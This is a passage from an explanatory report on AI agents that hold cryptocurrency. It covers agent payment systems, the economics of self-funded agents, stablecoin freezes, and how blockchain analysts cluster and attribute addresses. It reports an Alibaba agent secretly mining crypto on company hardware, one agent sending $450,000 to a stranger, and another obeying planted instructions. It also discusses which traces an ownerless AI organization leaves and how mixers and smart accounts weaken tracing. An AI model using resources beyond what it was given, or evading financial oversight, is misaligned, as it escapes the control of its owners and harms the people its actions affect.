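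ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026), the agent fills the basket, and the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then creates a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. At first, the wallet is available only to adults in the United States who pay for ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card.

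A card can buy a far wider range of goods than x402 can, and the user keeps the usual right to dispute a charge. But every purchase needs an identified cardholder, who for now must be holding the phone. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits such as a spending cap or a list of permitted goods. The agent could then shop alone for weeks, but the cardholder would still be charged.

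The card is likely to become the more useful of the two systems for an AI-run business with a human owner, even if it never replaces crypto for payments of a few cents. It is no use to an organization whose purpose is to have no owner on file. Gong's argument also favors the card. He argues that financial systems for agents become useful by widening the range of tasks people can safely delegate, not by giving agents as much freedom as possible.

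### How agents with their own wallets have fared

Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a crypto wallet, is the success story. Marino and Juels report that its wallet held a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which the chatbot promoted until the holding was worth over $1 million. That was its value on paper, because anyone who tries to sell a large holding of a joke currency is likely to push the price down before finishing.

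The case of Lobstar Wilde gives some idea of the difference. Its creator, Nik Pash, had told the agent to turn $50,000 into $1 million by trading. A stranger on social media then asked it for 4 units of the cryptocurrency SOL, worth a little over $300, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by pashpashpash, the agent decided to send about $300 worth of a token someone had created in its name. It bought the tokens, then checked its balance to see how many to send. But the wallet already held 5% of the token's total supply, a gift from the token's creator, and the agent had lost its record of the gift when its session restarted. It sent the stranger everything, 52 million tokens with a market value of roughly $450,000.

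No bank could recall the payment. *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Sends $442K to Beggar* adds that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. A bookkeeper who had forgotten an earlier deposit could have made the same mistake, but would probably have hesitated before sending that much to a man asking for help with a sick uncle.

AIXBT, a program that comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ether to a thief on 18 March 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The ether was then worth about $106,200. The thief got into the dashboard that controlled AIXBT and left two fraudulent instructions, which the program carried out.

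Accounts differ on whether the agent was tricked. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes the agent's own account as saying it "got baited" into the transfer, but notes that the same account gave the wrong figure for the loss. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, the agent's maintainer blames access to the dashboard and denies that anyone manipulated the agent. If he is right, the theft shows little about the agent's judgment, but it does confirm that someone else could tell the agent where to send its money.

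The Alibaba case is different because no one had meant the agent to deal in crypto. According to Marino and Juels, researchers at the Chinese company found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, using computing power to earn new coins. Mining needs no customer, bank or identity check, so it is one of the few ways a program can earn money without dealing with anyone. It does need computing power, and the agent was presumably using Alibaba's.

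We can't estimate a failure rate from these four cases, because people report the spectacular ones. But none of them shows an agent supporting itself by selling something useful to customers.

### Whether an agent can cover its costs

If an agent loses money on a week's trades, its owner can top up its wallet. An organization without an owner has to meet Qu and colleagues' condition that expected revenue at least match costs. This condition makes an agent's survival very sensitive to how often it succeeds.

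Suppose an agent takes on small freelance jobs. Each attempt costs $2 in model use and computing, and a customer pays $40 if the work is good enough and nothing if it isn't. (These prices are invented.) If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then

expected profit per attempt = *p* × $40 − $2

The agent breaks even when its success rate, *p*, is 2/40, or 5%. At 2.5%, it takes in an average of $1 per attempt and loses $1 after costs. At 10%, it takes in $4 and makes a profit of $2. A human freelancer who failed nine times out of ten would soon have no customers, but an agent with costs this low would make money at that rate if customers tolerated the failures.

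The 2.5% figure is the measured success rate that Qu and colleagues cite for an agent called Manus on the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses freelance projects such as 3D modeling and architectural design. The score dates from 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to what an agent could earn today. It is still an example of how an agent can be quite close to breaking even while failing almost every time.

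Even a profitable agent can go bankrupt through bad luck. If the agent with a 10% success rate starts with $40, it can afford 20 attempts before it needs a success. The chance that all 20 fail is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so about one such agent in eight would run out of money before its first sale. With $200, it could afford 100 attempts, and the chance of failing at all of them would be less than 1 in 30,000. Qu and colleagues accordingly expect a self-funded agent to keep a reserve. Somebody has to provide the first one, which is another reason to expect a human founder.

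Evidence about AI agents' real earnings is scarce. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also mention AI systems that reportedly cost about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running one of these around the clock would have cost the blogging agent about $168 that week, leaving about $32 for everything else. The agent also earned its money through online platforms, which may well want to know the identity of anyone they pay.

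Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. A high score on a skill test doesn't show that an agent is profitable, because it can finish a job perfectly and still spend more on it than the customer pays. The price of running a given model is falling quickly, but more elaborate agents use the model much more.

### Who can freeze the money

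If an organization earns a surplus and keeps it at an exchange, the exchange holds the private keys and can refuse a withdrawal, as a bank can.

Keeping stablecoins in a self-hosted wallet reduces the risk that an exchange will freeze them, but doesn't protect them from the issuer. A stablecoin balance is an entry in the issuer's smart contract, which can include a list of blocked addresses that the code checks at every attempted transfer. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the coins held there remain visible on the ledger, but the holder can no longer move them with the private key. Marino and Juels cite documents from Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, as evidence that these companies can block addresses and freeze or confiscate funds.

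An issuer can freeze an address without knowing whose it is. This matters when an AI-run organization has no registered company, because its victims may struggle to find a defendant to sue. If no human is behind the organization at all, a freeze may be their most practical remedy.

Agents are also unusually exposed to freezes. The x402 payment system lets software buy things without an account, but Hodge found that 99.6% of the money paid through it was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that Circle issues and can freeze. Hodge also found that nearly every seller in the catalog asks for USDC.

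Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who can block an address. Whoever has the key can spend them, unless there is the kind of agreement that changed Ethereum after the attack on The DAO. Other tokens vary, and finding out whether one can be frozen means reading its code. An organization that holds ether to avoid freezing risks a fall in its price. If it has $100,000 in ether and pays $8,000 a month in bills, it can last twelve and a half months at the current price, but only seven and a half if ether falls by 40%. It also has to find suppliers who take ether, or swap some for stablecoins whenever a bill arrives.

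Freezing has limits in practice. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them, and that some issuers and exchanges enforce their rules less strictly than others. The issuer also has to act before the money moves on. Agents' payments are easy to overlook because, as Hodge points out, they are too small to trigger most checks on value and so numerous that they constantly trigger checks on volume.

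An issuer can freeze only the addresses it knows about. If an organization splits its money among 50 addresses and the police find one, the other 49 remain usable until someone links them to the first.

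## Grouping addresses under one owner

To freeze the other 49 addresses, someone first has to work out that they belong with the one the police found. Analysts call this clustering. A cluster is a set of addresses that they judge to be under one party's control, even if they don't know who that party is. The ledger doesn't record common control, so analysts infer it with heuristics, which are rules of thumb based on transaction patterns.

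Researchers have tested the Bitcoin heuristics most thoroughly. These rules don't carry over to most x402 payments, which run on Base, a network that works like Ethereum. But the Bitcoin research still shows how well clustering can work under good conditions and how it goes wrong.

### Addresses that pay together

Ethereum keeps a running balance for each address. Bitcoin instead records separate sums, called outputs. The owner has to spend each output whole, like a banknote, and if no single output is large enough for a payment, the wallet combines several. The outputs spent in a transaction are called its inputs.

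Each input needs a signature from its own private key, so addresses that supply inputs to the same transaction probably have the same owner. This is the multi-input heuristic. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, considered it quite safe, because separate owners would have to reveal their private keys to each other. (In fact, people can each sign their own input without revealing a key, and some do so on purpose.)

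Suppose an organization owes one supplier 4 bitcoin and, a month later, owes another supplier 3. The table leaves out network fees.

| Payment | Inputs | Outputs | What an analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 from address A, 3 from address B | 4 to the supplier's address S, 1 to a new address D | One party controls A and B |
| 2 | 1 from B, which has received more money since, and 2 from address C | 3 to the other supplier | One party controls B and C, and therefore A as well |

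A and C end up in the same cluster even though they never paid together. If we draw every address as a point and connect the inputs of each transaction with lines, a cluster is all the points we can reach from any one of them by following the lines.

By April 2013, about 12 million addresses had appeared on the Bitcoin ledger. Meiklejohn and colleagues used the rule to group the ones that had ever spent anything into about 5.6 million clusters. By trading with Mt. Gox, then a leading exchange, they identified 20 separate clusters that all belonged to it, so the rule had clearly missed some links.

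The rule groups addresses by who signs for them, and the signer may not own the money. Some wallet companies hold their customers' keys, so Meiklejohn and colleagues treat the company as the controller of all those addresses. If an AI-run organization leaves its bitcoin with such a company, outsiders will see the company's group of addresses but probably won't be able to tell the organization apart from the other customers.

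### Finding the change

In payment 1, the inputs came to 5 bitcoin and the supplier received 4. The organization's wallet created a new address, D, to receive the remaining 1 bitcoin as change. If an analyst can tell that D received the change, they add D to the cluster, along with any address that later helps fund a payment with D.

But the ledger doesn't label which of the two outputs is change returning to the payer, so the analyst has to decide. Meiklejohn and colleagues looked for an address that had never appeared before, because a wallet often creates a new address for change, whereas a supplier may already have used its address with earlier customers. They applied this heuristic only if exactly one output went to a new address, and they skipped transactions that created new coins or sent change back to an input address.

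If the supplier's address, S, is the new one, the analyst may pick it by mistake. The result is a false merge, in which the organization shares a cluster with its supplier and everyone else whom errors have joined to that supplier.

Meiklejohn and colleagues had few known owners to check against, so they estimated the error rate from later behavior. They assumed that a real change address receives money only once, and counted an error whenever an address labeled as change received money again. Their first version labeled more than 4 million addresses as change, and they counted 555,348 errors, or 13%. Many of these came from gambling sites that pay winnings to the address that placed the bet, and the researchers concluded that those labels were correct. Ignoring these cases reduced the rate to 1%. Waiting a week before labeling an address reduced it to 0.17%.

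Even with a measured error rate of 0.17%, the rule produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that combined Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay, the drug market Silk Road and others. The researchers had to restrict the rule further and remove a handful of errors by hand. The true error rate could also have been higher than 0.17%, because their measure can miss an error when a supplier uses an address only once.

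### Why such a simple rule works

The best independent check of the multi-input heuristic came from a privacy flaw in some lightweight wallets. In 2015, Jonas Nick used the flaw to recover the addresses of 37,585 wallets for a master's thesis. According to Harrigan and Fretter, the multi-input heuristic alone could identify more than 69% of the addresses in such wallets.

Harrigan and Fretter studied Bitcoin's first seven years to find out why such a crude rule worked so well. One reason is that people reuse addresses, as the organization did with B. If it had received the extra bitcoin at a new address, payment 2 would not have linked A to C. Wallets also combine outputs more often than they need to, and each unnecessary combination reveals another link.

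Large services do the most to make the ledger readable. Harrigan and Fretter counted 1,955 clusters with at least 1,000 addresses, excluding an even larger one around Mt. Gox. They held 16% of all addresses and accounted for 23% of all transaction outputs. But not every large service forms such a cluster. The exchange Coinbase, for example, had no single cluster covering all its dealings with customers.

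Clusters also tend to grow slowly. When a transaction merges clusters, it usually adds one or two small ones to a large one. Two large clusters rarely merge, so analysts can treat such a merger as a warning sign. The Mt. Gox cluster, with more than 10 million addresses, contained many of these mergers. For a time, the exchange let customers import their private keys. It could then spend from their old addresses alongside its own, so the rule grouped their addresses with the exchange's.

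These reasons apply less to a small organization that avoids reusing addresses. *Bitcoin Battle* (2025) examines 984 addresses associated with three Russian intelligence agencies, largely through messages that someone wrote on the Bitcoin ledger. The multi-input heuristic sorted them into 879 clusters, so few of them had funded the same transaction. No cluster contained addresses of two different agencies, which is some evidence against false merges. But if the addresses are attributed correctly, an analyst who started from one of them would usually have found few or none of the others.

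An AI agent could easily create a new address for every payment it receives. But an agent that earns a few cents at a time would hold thousands of tiny outputs and have to combine many of them to pay an $8,000 bill in bitcoin. A business with many small customers may therefore reveal more of its addresses than one with a few large customers, however carefully its software is designed.

### Testing the rules against known change

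Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, ran the most thorough test of change heuristics. For ground truth, they used payments whose change address was revealed by the users' later payments. Suppose the organization in the example later spends the money at D together with money at A. The multi-input heuristic then puts D in the same cluster as A, which reveals that D received the change in payment 1.

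They found 53.41 million transactions of this kind with exactly two outputs and removed the doubtful ones, such as those in which both outputs seemed to return to the payer and those involving the Mt. Gox cluster. They also removed 15.17 million in which the change address was already known at the time, so no heuristic was needed. They tested 26 heuristics on the remaining 35.26 million transactions.

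Each transaction in the test has one output that is change and one that is a payment. The two error measures are

true positive rate = change outputs identified as change / all change outputs

false positive rate = payment outputs identified as change / all payment outputs

Every transaction has one output of each kind, so both rates are also shares of transactions. Each heuristic gives no answer for the remaining transactions. The last column of the table, calculated from the two rates, shows how often each heuristic is right when it gives an answer.

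| Heuristic | Reasoning | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locktime | Some wallets set an earliest time at which a transaction is valid, and the same wallet will probably do so again when it spends the change | 0.307 | 0.003 | 99% |
| Round amounts (one version) | People often pay round sums, which leaves an uneven amount as change | 0.420 | 0.006 | 99% |
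| Smallest output | A wallet would not add an input it didn't need, so an output smaller than every input is probably change | 0.306 | 0.026 | 92% |
| Address type | A wallet usually keeps its change in the same type of address | 0.237 | 0.031 | 88% |
| Output count | The transaction that spends the change will probably have the same number of outputs | 0.283 | 0.129 | 69% |

The locktime and output-count heuristics identify about the same share of change outputs, but the output-count heuristic makes 43 times as many errors. Even the locktime heuristic produces no result for 69% of transactions, so analysts combine several heuristics.

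Möser and Narayanan first combined the heuristics by vote. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn which heuristics are reliable in which circumstances. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, the vote found about 39% of the change outputs and the random forest found 82%. The random forest also did well on ransom payments that other researchers had identified, although those researchers had also relied partly on clustering.

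These results are impressive, but the ground truth depends on the multi-input heuristic being right, and it includes only users who eventually revealed which output was their change. About 39% of the test transactions had three or more inputs, compared with 8% of the other two-output transactions whose change was unknown. An organization that never links its addresses would not be in the test, so we should expect the model to do worse on the people who are hardest to trace.

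### How one wrong link spreads

Suppose an analyst applies the locktime heuristic to 10,000 transactions and the errors occur independently, at the rate in the table. The expected number of wrong links is

10,000 × 0.003 = 30

Most of the 30 bad links probably do little harm, because each attaches a single stray address to a cluster. But one of them might join a business with 5,000 addresses to another with 8,000. The resulting cluster of 13,000 would wrongly place 5,000 × 8,000 = 40 million pairs of addresses under the same owner. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a wallet program behaves unusually, it can cause a heuristic to make the same mistake thousands of times.

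Möser and Narayanan applied their model to about 300 million transactions whose change output was unknown. They accepted an answer only if the model gave it a probability of at least 99%, a threshold that had produced a false positive rate of 0.044% in the test. If that rate held, roughly 130,000 links would have been wrong. The result was one cluster of 223.9 million addresses. They had names for 273 clusters, mostly services such as exchanges and gambling sites, and 113 of these were merged into it.

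They call this cluster collapse and found a fairly effective way to prevent it. If the model is almost certain that an output pays someone else, the program may not later merge the payer's cluster with the recipient's. This rule stopped 413,608 merges, some of which were probably correct, and left only seven cases in which two of the named clusters merged.

The remaining errors depend on how cautious the analyst is. The number of cases rose from 7 to 12 when Möser and Narayanan allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%, and to 60 when they allowed 1%. An analyst who wants to find more of an organization's addresses has to accept a greater risk of including somebody else's.

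Grouping addresses too cautiously also distorts the results. Using only the multi-input heuristic, Möser and Narayanan traced 823,839 bitcoin from 15 online drug markets and similar sites to exchanges. Adding the change addresses raised the total by 13.8% overall and by nearly 70% for one market, Evolution. An estimate of an AI-run organization's spending based on an incomplete cluster could be wrong by a similar margin.

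### Pairs of addresses with known owners

Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, tested a standard set of heuristics against owners' names instead of revealed change. They started with about 100,000 labeled addresses and excluded those belonging to individuals. They sampled 500 transactions that involved at least two labeled addresses and checked whether the heuristics correctly grouped or separated pairs of addresses in those transactions.

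The researchers also tried to repair the clusters. They trained a neural network to represent each address as a list of numbers, with similar lists for addresses that the heuristics had grouped together. Within each cluster, a program then builds a tree by joining the most similar addresses first, and separates branches that are too different. In one cluster shown in detail, the last two branches to be joined were far enough apart to suggest that they might belong to different owners.

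| Share of all pairs tested | Standard heuristics | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner, grouped together | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Same owner, left apart | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| Different owners, falsely merged | 22.7% | 8.8% |
| Different owners, kept apart | 18.9% | 32.8% |

The standard heuristics falsely merged 55% of the pairs with different owners, which made up 41.6% of all pairs. The repair cut this error rate to 21% but raised the share of same-owner pairs that the method missed from 27% to 44%. Schnoering and colleagues average the success rates on the two kinds of pair, so guessing would score 50%. The standard heuristics scored 59.2%, and the repaired clusters scored 67.6%.

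These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.3% false positive rate, because the two tests count different things. Möser and Narayanan counted wrong choices between two outputs, while Schnoering and colleagues counted wrong pairs, and one bad link can create a huge number of wrong pairs. The sample was also difficult because it consisted of transactions in which labeled organizations were active, often presumably with each other, so the 55% is not an estimate for Bitcoin as a whole. Still, it suggests that an investigator shouldn't treat two businesses as one merely because the standard heuristics group them together.

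Researchers who have no confirmed owners to check against sometimes report how far a new method reduces the number of clusters. In *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) used computers in five countries to collect transactions before the network added them to the ledger. Some transactions never reach the ledger, for example because the sender replaces a slow payment with one that offers a higher fee. Both versions spend the same output, so they come from the same owner, and the abandoned version may include an address that the final one doesn't.

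Applying the multi-input heuristic to these transactions reduced the number of clusters by 2.3%, and three new heuristics reduced it by a further 9.8%. This shows that discarded transactions contain useful information, but it doesn't show how many of the new links are correct, because incorrect links also reduce the number of clusters.

### Why the Bitcoin rules fail on Ethereum

An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from one address with one balance, so it has no inputs to combine and no change to return. If an organization has 6 ether at one address and 4 at another, and owes a supplier 10, it can make a separate payment from each address, or it can first move the 6 ether to the second address. That transfer looks just like a payment to somebody else.

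Smart contracts make addresses harder to group even on blockchains that record outputs as Bitcoin does. On Cardano, anyone can spend money held by a contract if they meet its conditions, so a contract's address may appear beside the addresses of thousands of unrelated users. Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025) therefore had to exclude contract addresses from the multi-input heuristic in *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain*.

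Chegenizadeh and colleagues also grouped addresses that assign their staking rights to the same key. (Staking means committing currency to help run the network in return for rewards.) These clusters averaged 14.63 addresses, against 4.94 for the adapted multi-input heuristic, excluding single addresses and very large clusters. The averages don't show how many of the links are correct. Both rules rely on assumptions about behavior. The researchers argue that ordinary Cardano wallets only combine money that belongs to a single user, and that owners are unlikely to assign their staking rights to somebody else.

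*Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) summarizes three heuristics that Friedhelm Victor proposed in 2020 for grouping Ethereum addresses by owner. They use shared deposit addresses at exchanges, repeated participation in airdrops, and permissions to spend tokens. An airdrop is a giveaway of tokens, often with a fixed amount per address. If 50 addresses receive tokens from the same airdrop and then send them all to one address, the 50 probably have the same owner. Permissions can also link addresses, because an owner may authorize one of his addresses to spend the tokens at another.

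### Shared deposit addresses

Other researchers have adopted the deposit-address heuristic most readily. An exchange typically gives each customer a separate deposit address, then forwards the money to one of its main addresses. If two outside addresses send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer.

The exchange doesn't publish a list of deposit addresses, so the analyst has to find them. *Tutela* (2022), an open-source tool, looks for an address that receives a sum and soon afterwards forwards almost the same sum to a known exchange. It sets one limit on the difference between the amounts and another on the time between the transactions.

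For example, suppose address X sends 2 ether to address Q at 10:00. Ten minutes later, Q sends 1.998 ether to an exchange's main address, so Q is probably a deposit address. If address Y sends money to Q the following week, the tool groups X with Y. Tighter limits would miss more deposit addresses, while looser limits would include more ordinary addresses that happened to pass money on.

*Tutela* attributes any uncertainty in the resulting clusters to the difficulty of identifying deposit addresses. This seems too optimistic, because people can also send money to someone else's deposit address. If a freelance designer asked her clients to pay directly into her exchange account, the heuristic would group them all under one owner. An AI-run organization that pays many freelancers could easily end up in a cluster with their other clients.

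Coverage is also limited. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) used Victor's deposit heuristic to group 6.79 million addresses into 1.41 million clusters, or about five addresses each. Those addresses were only 2.93% of the 231.6 million that existed on Ethereum in May 2023. Many of the other 97% probably had owners with a single address, so the heuristic didn't necessarily miss them. But it only works on owners who deposit money at an exchange, and an organization that wants to avoid identity checks has a good reason not to do that.

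### Funding, timing and contract creation

Analysts can also look at where an address got its money. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) did this for validators, the participants who help confirm transactions and must each deposit 32 ether. For the 15 largest operators, it looked for addresses that had funded more than 100 validators, and attributed every validator funded by such an address to the same operator. It did the same with addresses that collected validators' fees, but only for validators that used no other fee address. It removed the labels from any validator that had more than one.

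Validators are unusually easy to group by funding source, because each one has to start with a large payment of a known size. For ordinary addresses, a common funding source can be much weaker evidence of a common owner. An exchange may send ether to thousands of customers from one address, and an analyst who didn't recognize the exchange would group all those customers' addresses under one owner.

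Funding is likely to be more informative about AI agents that work for one owner. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which each copy of an agent may keep its own wallet but pay part of its surplus into a shared one. Those payments would connect the copies on the ledger even if they never traded with each other. But two independent businesses that regularly pay the same supplier leave a similar pattern, so the analyst needs other evidence that the shared wallet belongs to the agents' owner.

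The x402 system makes one kind of funding evidence scarcer. An Ethereum address normally needs some ether for network fees before it can pay anyone, and whoever supplied that first ether is a likely owner of the address. With x402, a facilitator pays the fee, so an agent's address may hold stablecoins but no ether. An analyst can still see where the stablecoins came from, and Ling and colleagues used such flows to sort x402 payments into internal payments and possible trade. If they ever mistook a shared service for a common owner, some of the payments they called internal were real purchases.

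Timing can also help link addresses. A person who makes all his payments between 8 in the morning and midnight, Tokyo time, leaves the same gap every night at each of his addresses. Millions of other people keep similar hours, so this can narrow a search but rarely settles it. An AI agent doesn't sleep, so it would lack the gap, but it may have even more distinctive habits, such as paying its hosting bill 40 seconds after midnight every Monday. However, agents with unrelated owners could easily share those habits if they run the same software, and timing would then suggest a link that doesn't exist.

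Smart contracts provide a last group of clues, because the ledger records which address created each one. Merkle Science, which sells tracing software, uses these creation transactions to group addresses on Ethereum-type blockchains and on Tron. The company claims that this identifies an owner's addresses faster than waiting for deposits and withdrawals, but it is describing its own product, so an outside test would be useful. The method should work well for a DAO whose founders created all its contracts from one address, but badly when a single program creates contracts for thousands of customers or a hired developer creates them for several clients. Even a correct result identifies only who created a contract, and somebody else may control it now.

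### Accounts that are themselves programs

On Ethereum, the newer smart accounts weaken several of these clues at once. A smart account is a smart contract that serves as a user's account, so its owner can program rules such as a daily spending limit. This is attractive for AI agents, whose owners may want to limit what a confused agent can spend. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains how the main standard, ERC-4337, works:

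1. The user's software writes an instruction that names the smart account, says what it should do, and includes proof of authorization, such as a signature.
2. A bundler, which is a service that anyone can run, collects instructions and puts them on the blockchain.
3. A shared contract called EntryPoint checks each instruction and has the smart account carry it out.

A third party called a paymaster can also cover the network fee, as *SuperPaymaster* (2026) describes.

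The address that sends the transaction to the blockchain belongs to the bundler, and the address that pays the fee may belong to the paymaster. An analyst who took either one as evidence of common control would group all the customers of a busy service under one owner. To avoid this, the analyst has to read the instructions inside the transaction and treat each smart account separately. The public record makes this possible, but the analyst still loses two of the simplest signals.

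Smart accounts can also leave evidence that ordinary accounts don't. If the code or records of two smart accounts show that they accept the same key, an analyst has a very strong reason to group them. Shared unusual spending rules could be a weaker clue.

The distinction between the two types of account has also become less useful. Since an upgrade on 7 May 2025, an ordinary Ethereum account can temporarily act as a smart account. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how accurately anyone can cluster smart accounts or addresses known to be controlled by AI agents. Applying a Bitcoin error rate to AI agents' payments therefore means extrapolating from a different type of ledger and user.

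### Joint transactions, mixers and transfers between blockchains

Some payments are designed to defeat the heuristics. In a CoinJoin, several Bitcoin users combine their payments in one transaction, and each signs only for their own inputs. The multi-input heuristic wrongly assigns all the inputs to one owner.

Schnoering and colleagues tested address grouping on 500 CoinJoin transactions. Without special safeguards, standard heuristics correctly separated none of the pairs of inputs. The researchers' neural network, trained on 1,000 other examples, kept 63.4% of the pairs apart in its best configuration. In practice, analysts usually try to recognize CoinJoins and exclude them before grouping addresses. This avoids wrongly merging different people's addresses, but the analyst no longer knows which payer received which of the sums that came out.

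Mixing services leave a similar gap on Ethereum. Tornado Cash takes deposits from many users and lets them withdraw the same amounts later without showing which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. SZTAKI, a Hungarian research institute, did not break the cryptography, but it found several ways in which careless users had revealed the link between their deposits and withdrawals. The simplest is using the same address for both.

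One user's carelessness also makes the others easier to trace. If 100 people have made deposits and an analyst can match 40 of them to withdrawals, each of the remaining 60 is hidden among 60 people instead of 100. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) looked for such links on Ethereum, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain, using transactions up to August 2024. Its rule about reused addresses is probably quite reliable, but it only works on people who reused an address, and they may not be typical.

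Transfers between blockchains cause a different problem, because a cluster normally comes from one ledger. When an organization sends money through a bridge, that ledger shows only a payment to the bridge, so the analyst has to find the matching payment on the other blockchain, usually from its amount and timing. This may be easy for a $1 million transfer on a quiet day, but if the organization moves $500 while hundreds of other people are moving similar sums, several receiving addresses may fit equally well.

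Activity on a second blockchain can help an analyst group addresses on the first. *Airdrops and Privacy* (Harrigan, Shi and Illum, 2018) studies Clam, a cryptocurrency whose creators gave coins in 2014 to every address with more than a trivial balance on Bitcoin, Litecoin or Dogecoin. Owners could claim the coins with the keys they already had. If someone who had carefully kept two Bitcoin addresses apart for years spent the Clam coins from both in one transaction, the multi-input heuristic would link the two Bitcoin addresses as well.

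## Putting a name to a group of addresses, and how often that fails

To identify a cluster's owner, analysts need at least one fact from outside the ledger, such as a receipt, a forum post or an exchange's customer file. They call this step attribution.

*GraphSense* (2021), which describes an open-source tool for analyzing blockchains, explains how a single attribution tag can identify many addresses. If a tag shows that one address belongs to an exchange, the analyst can attribute every other address in the same cluster to that exchange, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them.

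This helps much less with a small organization. Its addresses may be spread over several small clusters, and someone would have to find a separate tag for each.

### Where the names come from

| Source | What it can reveal | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | An address that a DAO, a charity or a blackmailer has published, or that a government has put on a sanctions list | Anyone |
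| Test purchases | An address that a business uses for payments | Anyone the business will deal with |
| Tracing companies' labels | Names for a great many clusters, often without the evidence behind them | Paying customers |
| Exchange records | A customer's name, identity documents, bank account and logins | The exchange, and authorities with the legal power to demand them |
| Seized records | A service's own list of its addresses and payments | Police with a warrant, and anyone they share the records with |

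Suppose an AI-run business sells translations, and a journalist buys one for $5 in bitcoin. She now knows one of its addresses. If the business later spends her $5 together with other money, the multi-input heuristic links that address to the addresses that held the other money. But if a payment company collects the money for the business, she may have put the business's name on the payment company's addresses.

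Möser and Narayanan list other limits. Test purchases only reach businesses that deal with strangers, and they are hard to scale beyond a few hundred transactions. They also can't be made retroactively, for example from a market that closed in 2019.

Merkle Science uses tiny deposits to identify "nested" exchanges, which operate through accounts at larger exchanges. It follows each deposit through the nested exchange's main wallet and checks whether its database already has a name for that wallet. In its marketing, the company claims 100% accuracy for prominent exchanges, but it doesn't mention an outside check.

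Public statements are free to collect, but anyone can post somebody else's address and claim it as their own. *GraphSense* therefore emphasizes a tag's provenance, the record of where it came from. Its users keep tags in shared files, with a system that tracks changes. In police work, provenance is a legal requirement.

Exchange records are usually the most informative source. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives an example from India in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). An Indian exchange noticed customers who deposited the stablecoin USDT, sold it immediately and withdrew rupees to their bank accounts. Their IP addresses, which identify internet connections, were in Southeast Asia, and several customers had logged in from the same device. Staff eventually reached 21 of them.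 The authorities concluded that Indians working in scam centers, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their pay home. The ledger alone would have shown only stablecoins arriving at an exchange.

### How far the Travel Rule reaches

An exchange knows its own customers, but not necessarily the people they pay. The Travel Rule is meant to fill this gap by requiring exchanges and other financial businesses to obtain, keep and pass on details of the sender and recipient of a transfer.

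If an LLC run by AI agents sends $5,000 in stablecoins from its account at exchange A to a supplier's account at exchange B, exchange A has to send the LLC's details to exchange B. If the police can identify only one of the exchanges from the ledger, they can still ask it for the names of both the LLC and the supplier.

FATF sets the standard, but each country has to pass its own law. In its latest update, published in July, FATF (2026) reports that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey had done so. That is 83%, up from 73% a year earlier. Enforcement is well behind, since 55 of the 91 had not yet issued any findings or taken any action against an exchange over the rule. (The update's summary describes this as "almost half", but it is 60%.)

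The rule doesn't apply to individuals or to companies that only make wallet software. When money moves directly between two self-hosted wallets, nobody has to collect names or report suspicious activity. Under FATF's guidance, an exchange should still collect details of both the sender and the recipient when a customer sends money to a self-hosted wallet. But there is no second exchange to supply the recipient's details, so the exchange will often have to rely on what its customer says.

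The exchange also knows less about wallets further from the original withdrawal. If a customer withdraws $5,000 to a self-hosted wallet and the money passes through three more, the exchange may know who owns the first wallet but not the fourth. The ledger shows every transfer, but not whether the customer still owned the money at the end or had paid someone along the way.

Nobody knows how much money moves between self-hosted wallets. FATF tried to measure it but gave up on a definitive figure because different companies' data varied too much. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers, 58 called it high, yet only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess data on them.

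Exchanges can also obscure who is paying whom. A transfer between two customers of the same exchange usually appears only in the exchange's internal records, and an unlicensed exchange may never have asked who its customers are. FATF also describes offshore exchanges that open accounts at licensed ones while posing as retail customers. The police may then trace a payment to a well-run exchange, demand the customer's file, and get the name of a front for another exchange.

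An AI-run organization that earns stablecoins and pays its suppliers with them might not need an exchange, but its founder probably did. Somebody had to supply the first funds, and if they came from an exchange account, that payment stays on the ledger permanently.

If the organization offered trading services to others through smart contracts, FATF's standards would apply to whoever controls the contracts, as long as somebody does. Regulators rarely find such a person. FATF reports that 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service on their territory that fell under the standards, and only two had ever licensed or registered one.

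### The Bitcoin Fog trial

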